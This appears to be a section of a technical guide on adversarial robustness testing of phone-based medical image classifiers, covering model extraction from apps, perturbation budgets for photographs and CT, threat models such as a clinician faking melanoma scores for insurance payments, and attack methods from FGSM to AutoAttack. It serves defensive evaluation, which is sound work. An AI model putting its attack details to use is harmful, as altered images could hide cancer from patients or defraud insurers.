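Putting the classifier on a phone makes it much easier for an attacker to study. Weights can stay private on a server, but a phone app has to deliver them, usually as a file, to everyone who installs it. Huang and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who studies the model more realistic than one who controls a victim's camera. The attacker can install the app on their own phone and take as long as they need.

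Tsiatsikas and colleagues collect measurements of how well this works:

- A study of about 210,000 Android apps extracted 16,500 models. Taking the model out of the installation package succeeded for 48.81% of all models, or 33.83% when each distinct model counted once.
- An automated tool got the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%) working under the researchers' control, despite encryption and scrambled code in some of them.
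- Another tool converted 92.6% of 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common phone format, into versions that can compute gradients.

Phone formats only run the network forwards, but this does not protect it from the strongest attacks, which need gradients, because an attacker can convert the model to a format that supports them. In one study, white-box attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time after this conversion, compared with 10.23% for black-box attacks.

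Encryption offers limited protection because the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. However, Huang and colleagues stress that custom encryption and unusual software make it hard to recover a complete, working copy. Tsiatsikas and colleagues likewise report that the more advanced techniques, which read a phone's memory or measure its hardware, often fail outside the laboratory. The percentages come from general app collections, not from regulated medical devices, whose makers may or may not protect their models better.

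An attacker can sometimes succeed without the model file. Many developers fine-tune a public network, so an attacker can identify the likely original and use it to build perturbations. In one experiment in Huang's review, this method fooled 38 of 53 apps. In the 2018 medical experiments, attacks built on a separately trained surrogate with the same ResNet-50 architecture cut accuracy to 0.01% on retinal images, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin lesions. White-box attacks with the same budget cut accuracy to zero on all three.

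A phone app therefore needs a white-box test as its main result. If the developer believes the model is well protected, they can also report a black-box result and describe the protection. For a classifier on a server or a locked microcontroller, the black-box result can be the main one, but the white-box result is still useful because the protection can fail after the product is on sale.

### Setting ε for photographs and scans

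Published perturbation budgets vary widely. Huckelberry and colleagues treat 8/255 as the standard for tests on small hardware. Finlayson's 2018 paper used 0.02 but didn't give the input scale. That is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about two and a half if they run from −1 to 1. A small budget may be enough to find a weakness. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites results at 0.004, or one grey level on the 0–1 scale, where accuracy fell to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

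For an 8-bit photograph, the smallest meaningful budget ε is one grey level, because saving the file rounds off any change under half a level. At the upper end, ε has to stay well below half the contrast of the faintest important finding, because an attacker can darken a bright lesion by ε and brighten its surroundings by ε, which removes 2ε of contrast. If the faintest lesion that the device must detect differs from its surroundings by 10 grey levels, a budget of 5 can erase it, and the classifier would then be right to call the image clear.

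CT needs more care because its files hold more than 256 levels. They record density in Hounsfield units (HU), where water is 0 and air is −1,000, typically as 12-bit numbers with 4,096 possible values. A screen shows only part of that range at a time, called a window. Software often converts the chosen window to 8 bits before classification, so "2/255" can mean two very different things:

| Window | Typical width | 2/255 of the window | 2/255 of the full 12-bit range, as seen on screen |
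|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 80 HU | 0.6 HU | 102 grey levels |
| Soft tissue | 400 HU | 3.1 HU | 20 grey levels |
| Lung | 1,500 HU | 11.8 HU | 5 grey levels |

In every row, 2/255 of the full range is about 32 HU. On a brain scan, that is 40% of the range from black to white, and any radiologist would notice it. If 2/255 is applied after the brain scan is windowed, the change is smaller than the 1 HU steps in which the file stores its values. An attacker who edits the archived scan couldn't make a change that small, but one who alters the app's 8-bit copy could.

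The contrast rule also leads to different budgets for different images. If a liver lesion is 10 HU darker than the tissue around it, a budget of 8/255 in a soft-tissue window is 12.5 HU and can remove 25 HU of contrast. Even 2/255 can remove 6.3 of the lesion's 10 HU. A budget of 1/255 is easier to defend here, whereas 8/255 may be acceptable for a dark mole on pale skin. 16-bit files can add to the confusion, because 1/255 of the full range is 257 storage steps. Reports on scans should give ε in displayed grey levels and, where the scan has physical units, in those units too.

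Resizing changes the effect of an attack on the original file. Reducing a 3,024×3,024 phone photograph to 224×224 by averaging merges about 182 pixels into each new one, which cancels out fine patterns but preserves broad ones. Simple bilinear resizing reads at most four original pixels for each new one, so about 2% of the photograph determines the whole input, and an attacker could concentrate on those pixels. A tester who perturbs the 224×224 image directly should state that this assumes the attacker has access after resizing.

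JPEG compression can also remove a perturbation. It describes each block of 8×8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. With the brightness table that most software uses, the finest pattern is rounded in steps of 99 at quality 50 and about 20 at quality 90. Changing each pixel by two grey levels can change that pattern's strength by at most about 13. Rounding usually removes this change at quality 50, but at quality 90 it can exceed half a step and often survives. If the attacker alters images before compression, the test should save and reload every altered image at the device's own quality setting. The attacker may also plan for compression, so the failure of an attack that ignored it is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

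Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible without asking anyone to look for it. Finlayson's 2018 paper calls all its small-perturbation attacks imperceptible based on a qualitative judgement. A better check is to show clinicians altered and unaltered images on the screens they normally use, with zoom and contrast controls, first without warning them about alterations and then with a warning. The fake X-ray study showed that the warning can make a large difference. Visibility matters less if nobody with training looks at the image, as may happen with a screening app in a village clinic, where even an obvious patch could go unnoticed.

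No single budget suits every device, so a test of photographs might report results at 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. The tester should use the contrast rule and the clinicians' answers to choose the level for the main result before running the attack.

### Which wrong answer the attacker wants

A threat model should specify both the starting diagnosis and which wrong diagnoses count as success for the attacker. An untargeted attack on a seven-class skin classifier succeeds if it turns melanoma into basal cell carcinoma, but both are cancers, and the patient would probably still see a specialist. The attack that matters for safety turns a malignant lesion into any benign class, while a fraudulent dermatologist wants to turn a benign lesion into a malignant class. In a two-class model, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for any one image, but the two directions still need separate results.

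An average success rate can hide how much an attack's success depends on its goal. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) used a generative network to alter mammograms so that cancerous ones looked healthy and healthy ones looked cancerous. AuntMinnie's *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists* reports that the altered images fooled the diagnostic model 69.1% of the time. The model called 42 of 44 disguised cancers negative (95%) and 209 of 319 disguised healthy images positive (66%). Five radiologists who tried to pick out the fakes were between 29% and 71% accurate.

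These images are a different kind of attack from a small-ε perturbation because redrawing the tissue can remove the visible signs of cancer. The study also tested only one diagnostic model. But its results differed between hiding disease and causing false alarms, which is a good reason to count the two separately for any attack. The scoring later accounts for the clinical harm of each.

Here is a complete threat model for an imaginary app that classifies moles and supports insurance claims:

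| Element | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A clinician who owns the phone and earns a fee for each removal |
| Goal | Make a benign mole score as melanoma |
| Access | The saved photograph, before submission to the insurer |
| Knowledge | Full weights, recovered from the clinician's own copy of the app |
| Limit | Two grey levels per colour value, before JPEG compression at the app's setting |
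| Why not edit the result | The insurer runs the same classifier again on the photograph |
| Success | A melanoma score above the payment threshold after the insurer's resizing |
| Outside the test | Fake photographs, other patients' moles and modified apps |

The test images should include moles that dermatologists disagree about, because this attacker would choose them. An intruder who wants to hide melanoma would need a second threat model, with a different goal and probably different access. The success rates for the two attackers shouldn't be averaged.

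### What regulators ask for

Under US and EU rules as of December 2026, manufacturers should consider this kind of attack, but the rules don't set a value of ε or a minimum robust accuracy.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to submit a threat model for the whole device system, a security risk assessment and security test results. These requests appear in its cybersecurity guidance, which was revised in June 2025 and is separate from its AI guidance. The guidance is not binding, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act legally requires a plan for handling newly discovered vulnerabilities and a list of software components for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A pixel-level threat model like the one above fits into the system-wide threat model that the FDA already expects.

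The AI guidance is less settled. In July 2026 the FDA's website still labelled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) a draft that was "not for implementation", and anyone preparing an application should check whether that has changed. The draft covers what to include in a marketing application and how to manage a device after sale. Its cybersecurity section lists model evasion, in which someone crafts inputs to cause a wrong classification, among the threats to consider.

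Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. It also names adversarial examples explicitly and requires measures against them where appropriate. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as most diagnostic software does.

That requirement does not apply to medical devices yet. It was due to apply to AI in such products from 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI built into regulated products as 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) confirms that this includes medical technologies, which will have to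 meet both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations. The device regulations already require software makers to address information security, so manufacturers can't ignore attacks until then.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device regulations the main framework for medical AI. If the proposal passes, manufacturers may have to show that their products are protected against adversarial examples mainly under device law.

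## Generating the adversarial images

Once the threat model is written, the tester can compute the altered images. The tester should ideally start with the attack that needs the least computation and end with the one that needs the most. If a fast attack already brings accuracy to zero at the chosen ε, no further attack is needed to show that the classifier is vulnerable at that ε. Fast attacks also help check the slower ones, because a stronger attack that does less damage to the same network is probably misconfigured.

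Before generating the images, the tester should put the app's input scaling inside the model, so that the attack works directly on grey levels from 0 to 255. The tester should also run the network in inference mode. In training mode, MobileNetV2's batch normalization rescales each channel using the other images in the batch, so one patient's result would depend on which other patients' images were in the batch.

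### Random noise as a control

The first run adds random noise at the same ε, without using a gradient, to show how much of the damage any corruption of that size would cause. A fair control adds or subtracts exactly ε at every colour value, choosing the sign at random. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε has a root-mean-square size of only 58% of ε, so comparing against it makes an attack that uses the full budget everywhere look better than it is.

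*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) used an even closer match, shuffling the values of each finished adversarial perturbation among the pixels. It measured the damage by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. On retinal photographs with a budget of about 2.6 grey levels, a one-step attack cut AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled version left it at 0.85. At 7.7 grey levels, the shuffled version cut AUC to 0.73, so part of the damage at that budget came from ordinary corruption.

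Without this control, a result can be meaningless. El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026), in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, attacked a small MobileNetV3 that classified 94.91% of handwritten letters correctly. The Square attack, described below, reduced this to 3.54%, but so did plain Gaussian noise. Arabic has 28 letters, so guessing would score about 3.6%. Since noise alone reduced the network to guessing, the Square result can't be used to judge its adversarial vulnerability. On their other dataset, accuracy was 28% under noise and 24% under Square.

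### One gradient step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x_adv = clip(x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here x is the image, y the correct diagnosis and L the loss, which measures the network's error. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each colour value, and the method uses only the sign of each entry. Clipping then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats this step as part of the method in practice.

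FGSM needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. The gradient doesn't depend on ε, so the tester can reuse it for budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, with one extra forward pass for each. A large step sometimes overshoots, and the classifier gives the correct diagnosis again. An image that fails at 4 grey levels should still count as a failure at 8, because the smaller change also fits the larger budget.

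*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* stresses that FGSM was designed for speed, not for finding the smallest perturbation. So although a high success rate shows that a classifier is vulnerable, a low one is not evidence of robustness. If the classifier is undefended, a low rate is a reason to check the attack code for bugs.

### Repeated steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, use the standard form, which begins at a random point within the budget:

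x₀ = x + random values between −ε and ε

xₜ₊₁ = clip(project(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y))))

The step size is α. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, projection moves it back to the ε limit. Clipping then keeps all values between 0 and 255, as before.

For example, one colour value in a patch of glare on a skin photograph starts at 252. With ε = 4/255, the budget allows values from 248 to 256, and the step size α is 2/255. If the random start adds 1, the value becomes 253.

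| Stage | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | 253 | 253 | 253 |
| Step 1 | + | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Step 2 | + | 257 | 256 | 255 |
| Step 3 | − | 253 | 253 | 253 |

In step 2 the value overshoots both limits. Projection reduces it to 256, which is within the budget but too high for an 8-bit image to store, and clipping reduces it to 255. By step 3 every other value in the image has also changed, and the sign of the gradient has flipped, so darkening this pixel now increases the loss. FGSM, which uses a single gradient, would probably have left this pixel at 255. In practice, random starts are usually fractions of a grey level, so the tester should round the finished image to whole levels and classify it again before counting a success.

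The number of steps times the step size α should be at least 2ε, so that a value starting at the bottom of the budget can reach the top. Deem and colleagues tried two rules, α = ε/4 and α = ε divided by the number of steps. With the first, a value can cross the whole budget in eight steps. With the second, a value can move only ε in total, regardless of the number of steps, so one that starts at −ε can never rise above the original.

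Poor attack settings may explain an odd result in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models* (Akhtom, Singh and Chew, 2024). Akhtom and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using the model's own gradients. At ε = 0.05, its accuracy was 84.73% under PGD but 68.36% under FGSM. They suggest that PGD's gradual changes let the model adapt, but a trained network's weights don't change during an attack. Their description of PGD omits the number of steps and the step size. Their tables also show that they ran PGD on 2,220 images at that ε and FGSM on 5,256.

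FGSM outperforming PGD suggests an error only in white-box attacks. When the perturbations come from a different network, FGSM can be the stronger attack even if both are implemented correctly. In Bortsova and colleagues' tests on retinal photographs, with a budget of 1.3 grey levels, transferred FGSM images cut AUC to 0.56, while PGD images cut it only to 0.72.

### Checking that more effort no longer helps

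A PGD result depends on how long the attack ran, so the tester has to show that it ran long enough. The tester can fix a set of images, double the steps from 20 to 40, 80 and 160, and then repeat the attack from 5 and 10 random starts. An image counts as robust only if every run failed on it, so extra restarts can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. When doubling the steps or restarts changes the result for fewer than about 1 image in 200, more of either is unlikely to matter.

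A flat loss curve can also mean the attack is stuck. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, at a lower value than their adaptive method reached. The tester should therefore repeat the check with at least two other step sizes and a different loss.

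The choice of loss can affect an attack's strength more than the step size does. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy under Croce and Hein's adaptive method was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with the alternative loss described below. With cross-entropy, switching from the best fixed-step PGD to the adaptive method lowered average robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

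Adding restarts and steps to an attack brings sharply diminishing returns. An earlier evaluation of one defended model used 180 restarts of 200 steps, up to 36,000 gradient steps per image, and gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% with their full set of attacks, using far less computation.

If PGD has already brought accuracy to zero, there is nothing left to check at that ε. This is common for undefended networks, including the medical ones that Finlayson's group attacked. It is then more informative to find the smallest ε at which the attack still succeeds.

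### The smallest change that works

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest successful perturbation instead of the most damaging one within a fixed budget. An untargeted version minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c × max(z_y − z_other, 0)

where δ is the perturbation, z_y is the network's raw score for the correct diagnosis, and z_other is the highest score among the wrong ones. The first part penalizes large changes. The second part is positive for as long as the correct diagnosis leads, and zero once it has lost.

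The constant c balances the two parts. If it is too small, the attack leaves the diagnosis correct, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary, so the attack searches for a suitable c for each image. Trying nine values of c with 1,000 steps each would take 9,000 gradient computations per image, 450 times as many as 20-step PGD. Running the attack on a random sample of 100 images is usually a reasonable compromise.

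The tester gets an ℓ2 distance for every image. Sorting these distances shows what share of images the attack breaks at any ℓ2 budget, without another run. Each distance is an upper limit on the smallest change that would fool the classifier, since a better attack might find a smaller one.

This attack measures distance in ℓ2, so an image that fools the classifier counts as a success under an ℓ∞ budget only if no pixel changes by more than that budget. The attack also stops close to the boundary between two diagnoses, where rounding pixel values to whole grey levels can restore the correct diagnosis.

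### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's package of four attacks. They fixed the settings because careless choices can make a test overstate robustness. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

| Part | Method | Standard effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with automatic step size and cross-entropy loss | 100 steps |
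| APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB | Search for the smallest perturbation | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square | Random search using only the output scores | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) searches broadly at first, then more locally as it reduces its step size. The first step is 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget at once. In a 100-step run, APGD checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far.

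The two APGD runs differ in their loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness when the network is almost certain of the correct diagnosis, because its gradient then shrinks towards zero and the computer may round it to exactly zero. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by comparing raw scores, which are also called logits:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

The denominator of DLR is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For a correctly classified image with scores of 5, 3 and 1, cross-entropy is 0.14 and DLR is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the diagnosis and DLR unchanged, but cross-entropy falls to practically zero.

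The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack treats the boundary between two diagnoses as flat near the current image and moves towards the nearest point on it. It serves a similar purpose to the Carlini-Wagner attack but also handles ℓ∞ distances. The Square attack randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps a change if it reduces the lead of the correct diagnosis. Because it needs no gradient, it can reveal vulnerability in a network whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

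Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models that had no random component. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Using several different attacks was essential because some models resisted one attack but not another. One model had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-DLR. Another kept its full 79.28% accuracy under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square.

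An undefended MobileNetV2 will often fail at the first part of the attack. The tester can skip the images on which an earlier part has already fooled the model, so running the remaining parts then takes little compute.

Software defaults need checking before generating the images. The attack library Torchattacks runs APGD for 10 steps by default, while AutoAttack uses 100. The Torchattacks version of FAB also defaults to 10 steps and assumes ten classes. A seven-class skin classifier has only six incorrect classes for each image, so the number of target classes has to be reduced from the usual nine to six.

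### Two or three diagnoses

The DLR loss can't be used on a two-class model because its denominator needs the third-highest score, which doesn't exist. Substituting the second-highest score doesn't help, because the ratio is then −1 for every correctly classified image, and a constant has no gradient to follow.

The formula above works with three classes, but the targeted version that AutoAttack uses also needs the fourth-highest score. Therefore, only untargeted DLR works on a breast ultrasound model that chooses between normal, benign and malignant.

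For two classes, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, drop the denominator and maximize the remaining difference:

margin loss = z_wrong − z_correct

This is essentially the Carlini-Wagner loss, and it works inside APGD. Mahmood and colleagues needed it for networks that classify ballot bubbles as filled or blank. On one undefended ResNet-20, the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles they tested. The gradient vanished because the gap between the network's two scores was so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounded the probability of the wrong class to zero, which happens when the gap reaches roughly 100.

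With two classes and exact arithmetic, cross-entropy and the margin loss would give the same attack. Cross-entropy then depends only on the margin and rises whenever the margin loss rises, so the signs of their gradients agree at every point. If APGD does much better with the margin loss than with cross-entropy from the same starting points, rounding is probably masking the cross-entropy gradient. Comparing the two losses takes little compute and tests for this kind of gradient masking.

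A two-class test can therefore consist of APGD-CE, APGD with the margin loss, FAB with one target class, and Square. For three classes, the tester can use untargeted DLR or run the margin loss once against each wrong diagnosis.

Many two-class medical models output a single score s, but attack software usually expects one score per class. The tester can supply 0 for healthy and s for diseased, which gives the same probabilities. If the device flags disease at a threshold other than 50%, the tester should shift the disease score to match, for example by adding 1.39 to s for a threshold of 20%. Otherwise the attack may stop at a probability of 49%, which the device would still report as disease.

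### Attacks through a surrogate model

Computing FGSM or PGD images on a surrogate takes no queries to the target, but the attack's success depends heavily on how similar the two networks are.

Bortsova and colleagues attacked each target network with adversarial images made using another network, the surrogate. They tested three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in 88,702 retinal photographs, abnormalities in 112,120 chest X-rays, and cancer spread in 327,680 patches of lymph node tissue. The networks were Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, some trained from ImageNet weights and some from scratch. The table gives the average AUC under FGSM and 20-step PGD, which changed each pixel by at most about 2.6 grey levels, when target and surrogate were trained on the same images.

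| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target trained from scratch | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, both from scratch | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different architectures, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architectures, both from scratch | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

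An AUC of 0.00 means that the target scored practically every healthy retina above every diseased one. Pretraining made transfer far more effective on retinal photographs and somewhat more effective on X-rays, even between different architectures, but it made transfer less effective on lymph node tissue.

Bortsova and colleagues note that pretraining also improved ordinary accuracy most on the retinal images and not at all on the tissue images. They suggest that networks keep more of their ImageNet features where those features are useful, making two pretrained networks more alike. Three datasets are weak evidence for that pattern, but it fits the increase in transfer between architectures, which can't share starting weights. When only the surrogate or only the target was pretrained, retinal AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.86.

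Attacks were also more effective when the two networks shared training images. With the same architecture and no pretraining, retinal AUC under attack was 0.44 when both networks had the same training images, 0.56 when the surrogate had an equally large set from different patients, and 0.75 when it had half as many images. The corresponding figures for tissue were 0.41, 0.67 and 0.65. Earlier medical studies trained both networks on the same images, so they probably overstated the danger from an outsider without access to the developer's data.

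Keeping the training data private offers much less protection when the target and surrogate are both pretrained on ImageNet. In a further experiment, the target was trained on only 3,906 retinal images and the surrogate on 39,028 from other patients. The pretrained target's score fell from 0.88 to 0.13 under attack. The score of the target trained from scratch fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but that model was already a poor classifier.

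Neither architecture is compact, so the exact figures may not apply to MobileNetV2. However, MobileNetV2 classifiers are usually built from public ImageNet weights, and attacks on retinal images transferred best when both the surrogate and the target started from those weights. The tester's main surrogate should start from the same weights file as the product but be fine-tuned on different patients' images.

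A black-box report should give the worst result over several surrogates, because the loss in accuracy can depend heavily on which one is used. In Deem and colleagues' brain scan tests with FGSM at ε = 0.03, a network with dilated (spread-out) filters lost about 32% of its accuracy to perturbations from one related network on reduced-size images. It lost only 6–11% to perturbations from another family of networks.

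### Attacks through queries

If the app shows a score for each diagnosis, an attacker can use the scores to guide the search for an adversarial image. Estimating a single gradient by changing one colour value at a time would take 150,529 queries for a 224×224 colour image, one for the original and one for each value. The Square attack avoids this by testing changes to whole patches.

AutoAttack's 5,000 queries are a reasonable starting point but may be too few. One model kept 20.44% accuracy under Square, but when Croce and Hein allowed 10,000 queries and 10 restarts, its accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%. MobileNetV2 took 75 milliseconds per image on a Pixel 1, so 5,000 queries would take just over six minutes at that speed. Testing 500 images on the phone would take up to 52 hours, so it is more practical to run the search on a faithful copy of the model and confirm the results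 on the phone.

An app that shows only the diagnosis gives the attacker less information. A label-only attack, such as HopSkipJump, starts from an image that already gets the wrong diagnosis and moves it towards the original while keeping the diagnosis wrong. A binary search along the line between the two images finds the boundary where the diagnosis changes, to within one grey level, in about eight queries. The attack then tests small random changes near that point to estimate the boundary's orientation, moves along the boundary and repeats. With 100 such tests per round, 50 rounds would take about 5,400 queries.

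| What the attacker sees | Method | Typical queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Transfer from a surrogate | 0, or 1 to check the result |
| A score for each class | Square | 5,000 to 10,000 per run |
| Only the diagnosis | HopSkipJump or similar | Thousands to tens of thousands |

A label-only attack starts with an altered image that the classifier already misdiagnoses, then tries to shrink the change. It succeeds if it brings the change within ε before the queries run out, so the report should state the query limit next to the success rate.

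Some query attacks don't keep the perturbation within ε. Pixle, which El Khayati and colleagues also tested, rearranges pixels and can replace a black one with a white one. It succeeded on 99.98% of attacked images from one handwriting dataset, but this rate can't be compared with Square's because the two attacks use different threat models.

### One perturbation for many patients

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and can add to any image. The visible patches described earlier are also computed once and reused, but a universal perturbation is faint and covers the whole image.

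Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested such attacks on skin photographs, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. They fine-tuned seven architectures from ImageNet weights, none of them a MobileNet. To build the single pattern that a universal attack adds to every image, they went through the training images up to 15 times, adding a small FGSM step for each image in turn while keeping the total within a fixed limit. They then measured how many predictions the pattern changed on separate test images.

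| | Skin | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Training / test images | 7,000 / 3,015 | 7,840 / 3,360 | 1,800 / 540 |
| ℓ∞ budget in grey levels | 9.5 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| Predictions changed, Inception V3 | 90.0% | 73.9% | 79.8% |
| Same network, random noise | 11.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Range over all seven networks | 82.9–90.3% | 72.3–74.9% | 49.3–79.8% |

These perturbation budgets are larger than the 8 grey levels common in tests of small networks, although Hirano and colleagues call the patterns almost imperceptible. The percentages also include every changed prediction, even when the original was wrong.

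The attack often works by pushing most images into one class. The OCT test set has equal numbers of four diagnoses, so assigning every image to one class would change about 75% of a network's predictions, which is close to the rate for all seven networks. On X-rays, the rate levelled off near 50% for two networks for the same reason.

A targeted pattern is closer to the fraud in the mole example. With a pattern averaging about 3.3 grey levels per colour value (root mean square), Inception V3 classified 94.4% of the skin test images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% under random noise. The same attack on VGG16 led it to classify only 40.4% as melanoma.

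Universal patterns transferred poorly. Those made on Inception V3 changed about 45% of other architectures' predictions on skin images, 10% on X-rays and 2% on OCT. Targeted patterns did no better than chance. An attacker would therefore need the app's own weights or a close copy. They may not need medical images, because Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) showed in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* that universal patterns made from everyday photographs can also fool fine-tuned medical networks.

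For the skin images, building the pattern took at most 105,000 gradient computations, as many as 20-step PGD would need for 5,250 images. After that, the attacker only has to add the pattern to each image, which even a simple photo filter could do. The test belongs in the plan if the attacker has to act quickly or can't run the model at the moment of attack.

### The minimum set in current work

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and researchers still treated it that way in 2025 and 2026. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, call it the gold standard and use it as the main test for five skin-lesion networks, including MobileNetV2. However, Deem and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD in 2026, although they tried several surrogates.

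The most recent proposal would make AutoAttack stronger with little extra computation. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start APGD with cross-entropy loss and then switch to DLR. On one defended network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects in ten classes, this reduced robust accuracy to 67.67% in 276 seconds. Untargeted DLR alone reduced it to 68.23% in the same time, and targeted DLR reduced it to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Al-Najjar and Jelasity recommend replacing APGD-DLR with the hybrid.

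The saving is smaller for medical models because they have few wrong classes to target. The hybrid needs at least three classes. A refined version uses the tenth-ranked class, so it must be modified to run on a model with fewer than ten classes.

For an undefended compact classifier, the following set covers the same ground as AutoAttack and adds the controls:

| Attack | Settings | Maximum effort per image |
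|---|---|---|
| Random noise | ±ε at every value, 10 draws | 10 forward passes |
| FGSM | Same ε | 1 gradient |
| APGD-CE | 100 steps, 5 random starts | 500 gradient steps |
| APGD with DLR or margin loss | 100 steps per wrong class, 5 starts if there are only two classes | 100 gradient steps per wrong class, or 500 for two classes |
| FAB | 100 steps per wrong class | 100 gradient steps per wrong class |
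| Square | 5,000 queries | 5,000 forward passes |

Transfer attacks are added to this set when the report includes a claim about attackers who lack the model's weights. Label-only attacks are worth running mainly against a locked device that shows only a diagnosis.

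## Testing the quantized or pruned model that runs on the device

The strongest white-box attacks need gradients, which testers usually can't compute from the compressed file inside an app. They therefore often attack the original 32-bit (FP32) network and assume the result applies to the compressed model too. Published results conflict on whether it does, largely because researchers attacked the networks in different ways. Some found 8-bit networks much harder to fool, and others found no difference.

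### INT8 arithmetic on one number

INT8 quantization replaces each 32-bit value with a whole number from −128 to 127. Two constants convert between them. The scale is the size of one integer step, and the zero point is the integer that stands for a real value of zero. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives the formula for LiteRT, the current name of TensorFlow Lite:

real value = (integer − zero point) × scale

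For example, the ReLU6 function in MobileNetV2 always outputs a value between 0 and 6. Spreading the 256 integers over that range gives a scale of 6/255, or about 0.0235, and a zero point of −128. Suppose one channel outputs 1.3 at some position in the image:

1. Dividing by the scale gives 1.3 ÷ (6/255) = 55.25.
2. Adding the zero point gives −72.75, which rounds to −73.
3. The next layer reads this as (−73 + 128) × 6/255 = 1.294.

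Rounding can erase or enlarge a perturbation's effect. Every output between about 1.282 and 1.306 is stored as −73, so a perturbation that lowers an output from 1.30 to 1.29 does not change the stored value. One that raises it from 1.30 to 1.31 moves the stored value up one step, which turns a change of 0.01 into a change of 0.0235.

Weights have a zero point of 0 and use only the integers from −127 to 127. Each output channel of a convolutional layer has its own scale, which matters for MobileNetV2's depthwise filters. If the largest absolute weight is 2.0 in one channel and 0.02 in another, a shared scale of 2/127 would leave the second channel with only three possible weight values.

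Rounding the input to integers rarely removes the perturbation. The Keras version of MobileNetV2 takes inputs from −1 to 1, so the 256 grey levels map onto 256 integers, and changing a pixel by one grey level normally changes the stored input. The usual PyTorch preprocessing scales red, green and blue differently. If all three channels then share one quantization scale, about one in twelve pairs of neighbouring red levels round to the same integer, but levels two apart always round to different integers.

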